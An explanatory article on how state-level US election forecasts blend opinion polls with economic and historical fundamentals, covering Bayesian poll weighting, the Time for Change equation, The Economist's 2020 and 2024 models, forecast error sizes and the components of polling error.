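# Combining polls with economic and historical fundamentals in state-level election forecasts

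## What a state-level election forecast predicts and what it is made from

A state-level election forecast predicts how each US state will vote, with a stated degree of confidence. Forecasters mostly build it from two kinds of evidence. Opinion polls measure whom voters currently support. "Fundamentals" are conditions outside the horse-race polls that have correlated with past election results, such as economic growth, the president's approval rating, whether the incumbent is running again, and how the state voted last time. Neither is good enough alone, because polls from the spring of an election year have predicted November results poorly, and projections from history rest on only a dozen or so elections. Forecasters therefore combine the two and give polls more weight as the election approaches.

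### Why forecasts go state by state

Americans vote for president in November, but 538 electors make the formal choice. Each state has as many electors as it has members of Congress, according to USA.gov's guide *Electoral College*, and Washington, D.C., has three. A candidate needs 270 to win. In 48 states and Washington, the candidate with the most votes takes every elector; Maine and Nebraska award two to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district. Under winner-take-all rules, a larger margin in a state earns no extra electors, so a candidate can win the national popular vote and lose the presidency, as happened in 2000 and 2016. In 2024 Donald Trump won both, but with a larger margin in electors. He led Kamala Harris by about a point and a half in the popular vote and by 312 electors to 226, the count in the National Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results*.

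A presidential forecast is therefore 51 forecasts at once, plus a few for the districts in Maine and Nebraska. Most of them are easy. Linzer (2012), in *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States*, notes that most observers consider 30 to 35 of the fifty states safe for one party. The states also tend to move together. Lock and Gelman (2010), in *Bayesian Combination of State Polls and Election Forecasts*, found that the correlation between states' results and their results four years earlier was between 0.79 and 0.95 for every pair of consecutive elections after 1972. A correlation of 1 would mean that the earlier results predict the later ones perfectly, up to a shift or rescaling common to all states. A forecaster who predicts the national swing correctly can therefore predict most states well from their previous results. In a close year, though, small departures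 from a uniform swing can decide a swing state.

Senate races are state-level because the Seventeenth Amendment gives each state two senators, elected by its people for six years (Government Publishing Office, *Popular Election of Senators*, 2017). The methods used to forecast presidential races in each state carry over to Senate races. Hummel and Rothschild's *Fundamental Models for Forecasting Elections* presents state-level models for presidential, Senate and governors' races that don't use polls of voting intention.

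### The vote share and the chance of winning

Forecasters usually predict the two-party vote share, a candidate's votes as a percentage of the votes for the two major parties. In September 2024, for example, The Economist's election tracker put Harris at 50.1% and Trump at 45.6% of the intended vote, according to *Andrew Gelman's U.S. Election Model Is Tracking the Candidates' Chances* (Shea, 2024). Harris's two-party share was therefore 50.1 / (50.1 + 45.6), or about 52.4%. Leaving out other candidates makes little difference in most years. Andrew Gelman, a Columbia statistician who worked on that tracker and on much of the research behind it, notes in *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) that no third-party nominee has won a state since 1968.

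*Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) argues that predicting the winner directly, instead of the vote share, discards information. Almost any method gets a landslide like 1984 right, and in a near-tie like 2000 a method that names the winner deserves no more credit than one that calls the race a coin flip. Vote shares provide useful information in both cases.

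Turning a forecast vote share into a probability of winning requires a measure of uncertainty, usually the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical size of a miss. If the misses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two thirds of outcomes land within one standard deviation of the forecast and about 95% within two. In an example from the 2020 election, Gelman and colleagues assume that Joe Biden's forecast national two-party share is 54%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that he needs 51.7% to win the Electoral College because his votes are spread less efficiently across the states than his opponent's. His forecast share is 2.3 points, or 1.15 standard deviations, above that threshold, so under a normal distribution he has an 87.5% probability of winning. If the forecast share were half a point lower, at 53.5%, the probability would fall to 81.6%.

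A change in vote share too small for any pollster to detect can move the forecast probability of winning by six percentage points. People often confuse a 60% chance of winning, which describes a nearly tied race, with a 60% vote share, which is a landslide.

### Combining a poll with a projection

An election poll asks a sample of voters whom they would vote for if, as the 2008 Washington Post-ABC News tracking poll put it, the election "were being held today". In an evenly divided state, chance alone gives a 600-person poll a standard deviation of about 2 points. This is the error in measuring opinion on the day, and the error in predicting the November result can be much larger. Using Gallup polls from 1952 to 2004, Lock and Gelman found that, even after subtracting sampling noise, opinion in February had typically been about 8.6 points away from the eventual national vote. A larger sample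 would not reduce that gap.

One example of fundamentals is the pattern that the party holding the White House does better when the economy is growing and worse when it is seeking a third consecutive term. In 2008 the Republicans were seeking a third term in a recession, under an unpopular president, and the Democrat, Barack Obama, won with 53.7% of the two-party vote. Linzer collected the forecasts that political scientists had published about two months before that election, and they disagreed widely: one gave Obama a 72% chance of winning, one judged the race a toss-up, and one gave John McCain an 83% chance. All three used the same broad approach, with different choices of variables and past elections. Such projections also cannot be updated with news that arrives after they are published.

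Bayesian statistics offers a rule for combining polls with fundamentals. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the quantity of interest before the new data come in. In the leading election models, the prior for Election Day is centred on the fundamentals forecast (m) and has a standard deviation equal to the prior scale (σ_f). The likelihood gives the probability of the observed poll result at every possible level of true support. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood at each level of support, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, the updated distribution that takes the polls into account.

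An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the fundamentals forecast gives the Democrat 52% in some state, with a prior scale of 3 points, and a poll of 600 people then finds 48%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. When both distributions are normal, the rule reduces to a weighted average, in which each source counts in proportion to its precision, one divided by the square of its standard deviation. The prior's precision is 1/9 and the poll's is 1/4, so the weight on the polls (K) is

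K = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/9) = 9/13 ≈ 0.69.

The combined forecast is about 49.2%, which is 69% of the way from 52% to 48%. The posterior's standard deviation is about 1.7 points, smaller than that of either source. The poll lowers the Democrat's chance of carrying the state from 75% to about 32%.

That example assumes the poll was taken on Election Day with no error except sampling, which real forecasters cannot assume. When Lock and Gelman used February 2008 polls of nearly 600 people to predict where each state would stand relative to the nation, they added the drift in opinion between February and November, which raised the poll's standard deviation from about 2 points to about 4.6. Their prior, the 2004 result, had a standard deviation of about 3.7 points for a typical state. The poll's weight was therefore about 0.4 and the prior's 0.6. With sampling error alone, the poll's weight would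 have been more than three quarters. Much of the disagreement between forecasters is about numbers like these, which have to come from outside the poll.

Many models do this arithmetic on the logit scale. The logit of a share p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A share of 50% has a logit of 0, a share of 52.5% has a logit of about 0.1, and shares below 50% have negative logits. Using this scale keeps estimates between 0% and 100%. Near 50%, as in swing states, a step of 0.1 on the logit scale equals about 2.5 points of vote share. In a state where one party has 80%, the same step equals only about 1.5 points.

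### Why polls swing when results are predictable

Michael Dukakis, the Democratic nominee in 1988, led George H. W. Bush by 17 points in the polls at one point in the campaign and lost by 8. A forecast by the political scientist Steven Rosenstone, built on economic and political variables without horse-race polls, missed Dukakis's two-party share by 0.2 points. National polls from the same weeks in early September missed it by 2.8 points on average. In 1984 the corresponding misses were 0.3 and 5.3 points. Gelman and King compare these figures in *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*. The comparison is central to a puzzle they had posed in a 1993 article, *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable When Votes Are so Predictable?* If a forecaster can know the result to within a few points months ahead, it is unclear what the polls are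 measuring when they swing during the campaign.

They spent most of their effort ruling out explanations for the swings in the polls. Polls moved by 10 or 20 points, and sampling error accounts for only about 4. Question wording barely changed the balance between Bush and Dukakis, although it greatly changed the number of undecided voters. Voters also moved in predictable ways, which they would not do if they weighed all their information rationally. In the campaigns from 1964 to 1992, support for the Republican rose after every Republican convention and fell after all but one of the Democratic conventions. Conventions contain hardly any surprises, so fully rational voters would have allowed for them in advance.

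Gelman and King's explanation is that voters end up with "enlightened preferences". Early in a campaign most people have no reason to study the candidates, but they answer the pollster anyway, using whatever information they have. Dukakis, for example, had just finished a primary contest against Jesse Jackson, which made him look more conservative than he was. Over the following months the campaigns and the news media supply the missing facts, and voters settle on the choice that their party, their ideology and the state of the economy already implied. On this account voters need the campaign to reach that choice, but the particular decisions of two competent campaigns largely cancel out. Gelman and King therefore expected fundamentals to predict less well in low-profile or lopsided contests, where one side can outspend the other, and many Senate races are of this kind.

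The 1993 article became what Johnston and Lachance call the "charter statement" for current thinking about campaigns. Its positive case is weaker than its negative one. It used responses from more than 67,000 people in 49 polls from 1988 but had no direct measure of what voters knew at any point, and its abstract concedes, "We cannot prove this conclusion".

The main doubt is whether opinion moved as much as the polls did. When a candidate has a bad week, their supporters may be less willing to talk to pollsters, which shifts the poll even if nobody has changed their mind. Gelman and King considered a version of this idea and rejected it, because the share of respondents who gave no preference did not rise among Republicans during Democratic conventions, or among Democrats during Republican ones. Their test covers only people who took the interview, though, so it misses those who refused.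 Gelman later changed his mind, at least about recent campaigns, and he and his colleagues attribute much of the small movement in modern polls to this effect, called differential nonresponse. That doesn't settle what happened in 1988, when the swings were far larger. Still, polls drifting back to the fundamentals forecast are weak evidence that voters have been learning, since the drift could equally come from the missing supporters responding to pollsters again.

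Under both explanations, a sudden swing will probably fade. In *Understanding persuasion and activation in presidential campaigns*, Kaplan, Park and Gelman (2011) contrast this mean reversion with the common view of a campaign as a random walk, in which support is equally likely to rise or fall from its current level. If reversion is right, a good forecast should differ from the polling average because it already includes the expected return. Gelman and colleagues write that a well-informed political scientist in July 1988 should have been predicting a shift towards Bush while Dukakis was still ahead.

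Forecasters still disagree about how much swing to allow for. Polls have moved much less in recent campaigns than they did in 1988, and in 2024 forecasters were divided over whether that would continue. *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024) traces much of the difference between that year's models to this choice. FiveThirtyEight, the site Silver founded and later left, allowed for swings as large as those of 1988. The Economist and Silver assumed that polls would move only as much as they had in recent elections, so their forecasts were more confident.

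### How the blended models developed

Brown and Chappell (1999), in *Forecasting presidential elections using history and polls*, developed a way to update a history-based forecast with current polls and tested it on the national vote from 1952 to 1992. The polls improved the forecasts substantially and, when used properly, received most of the weight. Aaron Strauss used the same Bayesian updating in 2007, and Lock and Gelman applied it to the states in 2010, forecasting the national vote separately from each state's position relative to it. Linzer's model went further by incorporating every new state poll as it appeared, with the fundamentals forecast as the prior for Election Day. Kremp (2016) published a version that added national polls and correlated errors, written in Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian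 Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, based The Economist's 2020 forecast on Linzer's design. For 2024, Gelman, Ben Goodrich and Geonhee Han revised it to reflect the economy's shrinking influence on a polarized electorate and to allow for larger polling errors.

Wang's method in *Origins of Presidential poll aggregation* used state polls alone. He reports that adding fundamentals and poll adjustments improved accuracy in individual states but gave little or no advantage in predicting the overall result. He points to October 2012, when an average of fundamentals-based models gave Obama a 60% chance of re-election, while the polls-only method had given him more than 90% since the summer. Obama's win is only modest evidence for Wang's more confident forecast, because both forecasts favoured Obama.

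## Turning economic and political conditions into a forecast for each state

A blended model needs a fundamentals forecast (m) for every state before any polls come in. Most forecasters first predict the national vote from conditions that affect the whole country, then estimate how much each state's vote will differ from it. The national step relies on so few past elections that producing a forecast is much easier than estimating its likely error.

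### The national vote

The best-known national equation is Time for Change, by the political scientist Alan Abramowitz. Linzer used it for the forecasts he published on his website, Votamatic, during the 2012 campaign. Votamatic's *How It Works* (2012) gives the version he fitted to the 16 elections from 1948 to 2008:

V = 51.5 + 0.6 G + 0.1 A − 4.3 T

V is the two-party vote share of the president's party. G is the annualized growth rate of GDP in the second quarter of the election year, in percent. A is the president's net approval in June, the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove. T is 1 if the party has held the White House for two or more terms, and 0 otherwise. In 2012 growth was 1.3%, Obama's net approval was −0.8, and his party had held office for one term:

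51.5 + 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.1 × (−0.8) − 4.3 × 0 = 52.2

Obama won 52.0%. Under this equation, an extra point of growth adds 0.6 points to the vote, and an extra ten points of net approval add one point. Seeking a third consecutive term lowers the vote by about as much as losing seven points of growth.

The inputs move a little after the forecaster first uses them. The government's estimate of second-quarter growth in 2012 went from 1.5% to 1.7% to 1.3% between July and September, which changed the forecast by about a quarter of a point. The forecaster's own choices matter more. Abramowitz (2012) had noticed that his equation overestimated the winner of the popular vote in each of the four elections since 1996. Linzer's version shows the same pattern even though those elections helped to determine its coefficients:

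| Election | Equation's share for the president's party | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 57.3% | 54.7% |
| 2000 | 54.0% | 50.3% |
| 2004 | 53.0% | 51.2% |
| 2008 | 44.3% | 46.3% |

All four results were closer to 50% than the equation implied. Abramowitz attributes this to polarization, which leaves fewer voters willing to cross party lines and so reduces the effect of good or bad conditions on a party's vote. He added a variable that lowers the predicted vote of the candidate favoured by the fundamentals by 2.76 points in elections from 1996 on. This cut the advantage of a first-term president from 5.2 points to about 2.5 and brought the fitted values for 1996 and 2004 to within 0.2 points of the results. In August 2012 he used the corrected equation to forecast 50.6% for Obama (Abramowitz 2013, *Election Forecast*). That was 1.4 points too low, while Linzer's forecast from the old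 equation missed by 0.2. One election can't settle which version is better, but the corrected equation fitted the elections that had prompted the correction much more closely than it fitted the next one.

Linzer told a reader of Votamatic that staying with the old equation was "sort of an arbitrary choice", apart from its good record. The choice mattered early in the campaign, when there were few polls to correct it. Votamatic's *Just to Clarify* (2012) reports how Obama's chance of re-election changed when Linzer varied only the national forecast. The chance was 97% with a forecast of 52.7%, his estimate at the time, 89% with 51.7%, and 81% with 50.7%.

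### From the nation to the states

Linzer converts the national forecast into state forecasts using uniform swing, the tendency since 1980 for a party's support to rise or fall by similar amounts in every state. For 2008, Time for Change predicted 54.3% of the national two-party vote for Obama, using data available about ten weeks before the election. That was 5.5 points more than the 48.8% that the Democrat, John Kerry, had won in 2004, so Linzer added 5.5 points to Kerry's share in every state.

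Linzer then adjusted for home states, where earlier research had found that a presidential candidate gains about 6 points. He added 6 points to the Democratic share in Obama's home state of Hawaii and subtracted 6 in McCain's Arizona. He also removed the home-state bonuses from the 2004 results, since they would not recur, by subtracting 6 points from the Democratic share in Kerry's Massachusetts and adding 6 in George W. Bush's Texas.

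The resulting forecasts missed the actual state results by 2.6 points on average and were wrong about the winner in Arkansas, Indiana, Missouri and North Carolina. The national forecast was only 0.6 points too high, so most of the state error must have come from states where the vote shifted differently than it did nationally. In Indiana, for example, the forecast for Obama was about 45%, and he won 50.5%.

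Linzer had also made an earlier forecast from first-quarter growth and March approval. It put Obama at 56.8% nationally, 3.1 points too high, and its average state error was 3.4 points. A forecast with no national equation, which gave each state its average Democratic share over the previous four elections, had an average state error of 4.2 points. The economic and approval data were therefore useful, but even a nearly perfect national forecast left a typical state error of more than 2 points.

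In 2012 the uniform-swing assumption held up better. Linzer lowered Obama's 2008 share in every state by 1.3 points and again adjusted for home states. The drop from 53.7% to the final forecast of 52.2% is 1.5 points, but 1.3 matches the forecast he would have made when estimated growth was still 1.7%. Votamatic's *Evaluating the Forecasting Model* (2012) found that the swings between the two elections were very close to uniform, so polls could do little to improve the state forecasts.

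### The Economist's models of 2020 and 2024

According to Heidemanns and colleagues, The Economist's 2020 forecast began from Time for Change but replaced each of its parts with something more elaborate. Morris (2020) describes the resulting model in *Innovations in poll aggregation and election forecasting*. Because a single quarter's GDP growth is a noisy measure of the economy, the model used an index of eight economic variables, each measured in standard deviations above or below its average annual growth. It also used presidential approval, whether the incumbent was on the ballot, and polarization, measured by the share of swing voters in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey.

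The model multiplied the economic index by the polarization measure and by the incumbency variable. This interaction makes the effect of growth depend on the other two variables, so the same growth can win fewer votes when there are few swing voters. Abramowitz's correction applied a fixed adjustment from 1996 on, whereas this model lets the economy's influence change gradually with the electorate.

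With 18 elections, from 1948 to 2016, a regression that can choose freely among many economic variables will find patterns that are only coincidences. Ordinary regression picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared misses as small as possible. The Economist used elastic net regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. In outline, it minimizes

(sum of squared misses) + λ × [α × (sum of |b|) + (1 − α) × (sum of b²)],

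where the b's are the coefficients. The number λ sets how heavy the penalty is, and α divides it between the two kinds of size. The penalty on absolute values can push a weak variable's coefficient all the way to zero, and the penalty on squares shrinks the coefficients of related variables together. If λ is zero, the result is ordinary regression. A large λ leaves a forecast close to the historical average.

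Morris's team set the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted the model to all elections but one, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for every election. The root-mean-square error of these predictions was 2.6 points of the two-party vote.

A separate regression then predicted each state's lean, the difference between its Democratic share and the nation's. Its inputs were the state's lean in each of the last two elections and a home-state effect that varied with the size of the state. Uniform swing is a special case of this model in which the lean from the last election carries over unchanged and the lean from the election before has no weight. To combine the two regressions, the team simulated many outcomes, including errors in both the national forecast and the leans. The simulations gave the mean and standard deviation for each state's prior.

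The Economist's *Five months out, Donald Trump has a clear lead over Joe Biden* lists three national factors in the revised model for 2024: approval, incumbency and the economy. The revision reduced the economy's influence specifically for presidents seeking re-election. Reuning and Dooley (2024) reviewed that year's models and note that The Economist's variable-selection procedure produced a set much like Abramowitz's. Other forecasters often disclosed only that they used an "economic index", and Reuning and Dooley could not tell how much the choice of economic measure matters.

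The Economist also defined incumbency differently. Abramowitz's 2012 equation gives a bonus to a first-term president who is running again. The 2024 model instead has a "term penalty" for a party that tries to hold the White House for more than eight years, which has succeeded only once since 1950. In the 16 elections Linzer used, the two variables are identical, because every time a party had held office for only one term, its nominee was the sitting president. Those elections therefore can't show whether voters were favoring a sitting president or penalizing a party for its longer time in office.

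After Joe Biden withdrew in July 2024 and Harris replaced him, it mattered whether a model gave a bonus to first-term presidents or penalized parties that had held the White House for more than one term. Harris was not the president, so she would have lost Biden's bonus but still avoided the penalty, since her party had held the White House for only one term. The bonus is 4.4 points in Abramowitz's 2012 equation, several times Trump's eventual lead. For 2024, Abramowitz defined the factor by how long the party had held the White House. His forecast, published by Rasmussen Reports as *Time for Change Model Predicts Close Election*, gave Harris a narrow advantage, but Trump won the popular vote.

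Apart from the home-state adjustment, The Economist's model doesn't account for who the nominees are. In *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election*, Gelman defends this by citing a long-standing consensus among political scientists that the candidate makes little difference in presidential elections, except that moderates have a slight advantage. A commenter objected that past nominees had been too similar to test the idea, and that Trump was unlike any of them. Gelman replied that Trump had done about as well in 2016 and 2020 as the fundamentals suggested. Those results are some evidence for the consensus, though both involve the same unusual candidate.

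### State economies and state approval

Time for Change and The Economist's model apply national conditions to every state. Enns, Colner, Kumar and Lagodny built a model that uses each state's own economy and its residents' opinion of the president. ICPSR's *Proven forecasting model predicted Harris loss to Trump in US presidential race* summarizes their 2024 forecast.

The economic data come from an index that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia calculates for each state from employment, working hours in manufacturing, unemployment and wages. Growth close to the election counts more than earlier growth. Approval is harder to measure, because a national survey interviews only a few people in a small state such as Wyoming. The team pooled 89 surveys to estimate approval in each state among people of each combination of age, education, race, sex and other traits, then weighted each estimate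 by the number of such people in the state, according to the census. Other inputs include the state's lean at the last election and the home states of the candidates and their running mates.

Harris's candidacy was also a problem for this team because their model used the president's approval rating and she was the vice president. They tried shifting approval by the difference between the vice president's net rating and the president's, and tested this on 1988 and 2000, when sitting vice presidents ran. The number of states the model got wrong fell from eight to seven in 1988 and from ten to six in 2000, so they adopted the adjustment. Two elections are little evidence for a rule, but the team had decided in advance to drop the adjustment if it did not help. With data from 100 days before the election, the model predicted that Harris would get 49.7% of the two-party vote and gave her about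 a 25% chance of winning the Electoral College. Her actual share was about half a point lower.

To test the method on earlier elections, the team forecast each one using only the elections before it. The average state error was 3.4 points from 1984 to 2020 and 2.8 points since 2000. The largest miss was in Arkansas in 1992, where the model underestimated Bill Clinton by 16 points. Linzer's simple method had an average state error of 2.6 points in 2008. The comparison is rough because it uses a single election in which the national forecast happened to be good, but it gives no sign that state-level data have made these forecasts much more accurate.

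The state model uses 561 results, from 11 elections in 50 states and Washington, D.C., but these provide less evidence than 561 independent results would, because most of the error in one state in a given year is shared with other states. Gelman and colleagues make the same point about checking forecasts, noting that counting states separately does not turn ten national elections into 500 independent data points. State data can show that Ohio differs from Florida, but they add much less information about how strongly voters respond to a national recession.

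### How large the error is

The forecaster has to attach a standard deviation to m, and the easiest one to calculate, the equation's error on the elections it was fitted to, is too small. Linzer's Time for Change equation has a root mean square error of 1.7 points on the 16 elections it was fitted to, and it explains 90% of the variance in their results. The 2004 version explained just over 90% and predicted 53.7% for George W. Bush, who won 51.2% (Emory University 2004). The 2016 version had an adjusted R-squared of 0.90, according to the Center for Politics, and predicted that Trump would win a majority of the two-party vote, which he lost by more than 2 points. Explaining 90% of the variance leaves more uncertainty than it seems to, because the results include landslides such as 1964 and 1972, and in a close election an error of 1.7 points is enough to get the winner wrong.

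The fitted error also understates the error to expect in a new election, because the equation's four coefficients are estimated from only 16 elections and slightly fit the chance features of those years. Predicting each election from the other 15 corrects for this and raises the root mean square error to about 2.1 points. The biggest change is in 2000, where the miss grows from 3.7 points to about 4.5. Morris reports a corresponding error of 2.6 points for The Economist's more complicated model, which covers two more elections.

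Even leave-one-out testing overstates a model's accuracy. It estimates the coefficients without the held-out election, but forecasters design the model and choose its variables based on how every election turned out. Abramowitz's polarization correction would do well in such a test because he designed it around the four elections it improved. The test also uses later elections to predict earlier ones, which no forecaster can do.

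Published forecasts avoid these problems because they were made before the vote. *The Campbell Collection of Presidential Election Forecasts, 1984–2016* (Cuzán 2020) reviews forecasts by political scientists, and the accompanying *Data Appendix* lists 63 of them with their errors. Abramowitz's eight forecasts missed by an average of 1.9 points. Across all 63, the average miss was 2.6 points and the root mean square error was 3.4, twice the fitted error of Time for Change. Some of these models also used horse-race polls, which should have reduced their errors.

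Errors in different forecasts are not independent. All seven forecasts for 2000 overestimated Al Gore's vote, by between 2.5 and 10 points, so averaging them would still have left an error of almost 6 points.

Lauderdale and Linzer (2015), in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?*, argue that most forecasts from fundamentals overstate how much we can learn from the past. They say forecasters usually overlook uncertainty about the coefficients, about which variables and equation form to use, and about how the popular vote translates into Electoral College votes. Their Bayesian state-level model accounts for all three, and they applied it to the elections from 1952 to 2012. They concluded that, with predictors of typical strength, a 95% interval should extend about 7 points either side of a national forecast and 10 points either side of a state forecast. Under a normal distribution,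 these correspond to standard deviations of roughly 3.6 and 5.1 points.

For the 2012 Time for Change forecast, the textbook formula for the error of a new prediction, which includes uncertainty in the coefficients, gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 points and a 95% interval of just under 5 points either side. Without that uncertainty the standard deviation would be 2.0, so it adds little here. Most of the gap between 2.2 and 3.6 would have to come from doubt about whether this is the right equation. The 3.6 figure is also close to the 3.4-point error in the published forecasts. On a forecast of 52.2%, using 3.6 instead of 2.2 lowers Obama's chance of winning the popular vote from 84% to 73%.

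Abramowitz's record is the best argument for a smaller error. His forecasts have missed by about 2 points on average, which he notes is close to the error of the final pre-election Gallup poll. But the *Data Appendix* covers more than a dozen forecasters, one of whom was bound to have a better record than most, and nobody could have known in 1988 that it would be Abramowitz. *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* takes this as a reason to combine forecasts made with different methods and data instead of picking the best one in advance.

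Later models have partly dealt with the criticism. Morris's simulations include errors in both the national and the state regressions. Enns and his co-authors ran 70,000 simulations that varied the coefficients and the residual error. They also varied one design choice, the weight given to recent economic growth. Both carry the uncertainty through to the Electoral College, but neither allows for the possibility that a quite different set of variables would have been better.

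A forecast made in June can also be wrong because economic and political conditions may change before November. The Economist's 2020 model treated each day's approval and economic figures as if they would hold until the election. Gelman and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the model, considered this a flaw and expected that a version allowing for such changes would have given Biden a lower chance of winning in its early forecasts.

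More testing will not soon settle how wide the forecast interval should be. The outcome should fall outside a correct 95% interval once in 20 elections, and Gelman and colleagues point out that 20 presidential elections take 80 years.

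## Why single polls are noisy and how a model corrects them

Polls supply far more data than the few past elections behind a fundamentals forecast, but a single poll can miss the result for several reasons at once. Its sample may differ from the electorate by chance. Pollsters also differ in how they reach people, weight the answers and identify likely voters, and sometimes they all make the same mistake. The Economist's 2020 model has separate terms for these errors because averaging many polls reduces some of them but not the mistakes that all pollsters share.

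### The sampling error of an 800-person poll

Suppose that exactly half of a state's voters support the Democrat, and a pollster interviews 800 people who each name one of the two major candidates. If every voter is equally likely to end up in the sample, the number choosing the Democrat follows a binomial distribution, the same one that describes the number of heads in 800 tosses of a fair coin. The expected number is 400, and the standard deviation is

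√(800 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 14.1 people,

or about 1.8% of the sample. About 95% of such polls will land within two standard deviations of the truth, between 46.5% and 53.5%. This is the familiar margin of error of plus or minus 3.5 points. It applies to one candidate's share. The margin on the lead is twice as large, about 7 points, since each point one candidate gains comes from the other.

Real poll samples are not random draws. More than 90% of the people sampled for election surveys don't respond, according to *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018). Pollsters compensate by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and race. Weighting can reduce bias, but it usually adds noise because the result depends more on a few people's answers. Shirani-Mehr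 and colleagues estimate that for some leading polls the true standard error is about 30% larger than the simple formula gives, which would raise the margin of error for an 800-person poll from 3.5 points to about 4.5. Pollsters often publish the figure from the simple formula.

### The poll equation

In the version of the model that Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the US Presidential Election*, published shortly before the vote, a state poll enters through two lines:

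yᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, θᵢ)

logit(θᵢ) = μ + c + r + m + zε + ζ + ξ

Here yᵢ is the number of respondents in poll i who support the Democrat, nᵢ is the number who support either major candidate, and the symbol ~ means that yᵢ follows the distribution on its right. The binomial line accounts for sampling error. θᵢ is the Democratic share that the pollster would get by running the same poll, flaws included, on an enormous sample. If sampling were the only problem, logit(θᵢ) would equal μ, the latent trend in that state on that day. The other terms are errors:

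| Term | What it represents | Which polls have it in common |
|---|---|---|
| c | House effect, a pollster's usual lean | All polls by that pollster |
| r | Population polled, such as likely voters or all adults | All polls of that population |
| m | Interview mode, telephone or online | All polls using that mode |
| zε | Partisan non-response | Polls around the same date that don't adjust for party |
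| ζ | Poll-specific noise | None |
| ξ | Shared polling error | All polls in that state |

A house effect can come from a single weighting decision. Morris's newsletter, Strength In Numbers, runs a monthly poll with the firm Verasight and weights it to census figures, the 2024 election result and a three-year average of party identification from Pew Research Center. The newsletter's *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (2026) shows that the Democratic lead changes with the party target, so two competent pollsters can report different leads from the same interviews.

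The model estimates house effects by comparing pollsters. If one firm's polls run 2 points more Democratic than other firms' polls in the same states and weeks, most of that gap goes into the firm's house effect, c, and the estimate of μ moves less. Each c has a normal prior centred on zero, so the correction is small for a firm with only two polls and nearly complete for a firm with forty. The terms for population and mode work the same way.

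The partisan term adjusts for differential nonresponse. In this term, z is 0 for pollsters that already correct for the problem by weighting on party or past vote, and 1 for the rest. The model estimates ε from the gap between the two groups of polls. Each day's ε is a fraction of the previous day's plus a random change, and the prior for that fraction has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At 0.7, a burst of enthusiasm loses about half its effect in two days and more than 80% in five, which suits the aftermath of a convention or a debate.

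This correction compares adjusted polls with unadjusted ones, which are becoming less common. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Neal Rothschild, Axios, 2026) cites a Pew analysis that found nearly 70% of national polls used some form of political weighting in 2024. If every pollster adjusted, there would be no data to estimate ε, and any mistake in the adjustment would become part of the shared error ξ.

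Poll-specific noise, ζ, covers whatever else makes one poll differ from another, including the extra noise from weighting. State polls share one standard deviation for ζ, and national polls share another.

In an invented example, true support for the Democrat is 51%, a logit of 0.04. The pollster leans slightly Democratic (+0.03), the population and mode terms are −0.02 and +0.01, the party term is 0 because the pollster adjusts for party, the poll's own noise is +0.02, and every poll in the state understates the Democrat (−0.06). Adding these to 0.04 gives 0.02, so θ is 50.5%. With 800 respondents the expected count is 404, but the forecaster sees only the actual count, which sampling error moves up or down by about 14.

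### How national polls enter

A national poll measures no single state, but it does constrain all of them together. Its equation replaces μ with a weighted sum over the 50 states and Washington, D.C.:

logit(θᵢ) = Σ wₛμₛ + c + r + m + zε + ζ + Σ wₛξₛ

The weight wₛ reflects the size of state s in the national electorate. A national poll showing the Democrat 2 points higher than expected therefore raises the estimates for many states a little, and state polls determine how the increase is divided among them.

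Averaging the states' logits only approximates the national vote share. In a country of two equal states, one at 80% and one at 40%, the national share is 60%, but averaging the logits gives 62%. Most real states are much closer to 50%, where the logit scale is nearly linear, so the error is small.

The last term matters more. National polls include the weighted sum of the same state errors, so they aren't an independent check on state polls.

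### How far real errors exceed the stated margin

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues measured these errors by comparing 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The root mean square error was 3.5 points of the two-party share, about twice what the stated margins imply. It was 3.7 points for Senate polls and 3.9 for governors' polls, compared with about 2 from random sampling alone, but only 2.5 for presidential polls. The polls' 95% intervals contained the result for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of governors' polls and 88% of presidential polls.

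Errors of this size could come from extra noise in individual polls or from an error shared by all the polls in a race. To tell these apart, the researchers simulated unbiased polls with twice the normal sampling variance. Averages of the simulated polls stayed much closer to the election results than averages of the real ones, especially in Senate and governors' races. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate the average size of the shared error, which was 2.1 points for Senate races, 2.3 for governors' races and 1.2 for presidential races.

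The difference between the two kinds of error decides how much a polling average is worth. If shared errors follow a normal distribution around zero, an average size of 2.1 points corresponds to a shared polling error (σ_e) of about 2.6 points. Removing that from the 3.7-point total leaves about 2.6 points for each Senate poll's own error. Averaging shrinks only the second part:

| Senate polls averaged | Typical error of the average | Typical error if all errors were independent |
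|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 points | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

An unlimited number of Senate polls is only about as informative as two polls with fully independent errors. Sampling error and poll-specific noise average out as polls accumulate, but the error shared by all polls does not shrink. House effects average out as the number of pollsters grows, if their leans balance. Mode and population effects average out less reliably, because there are only a few modes and populations and most late polls use the same ones.

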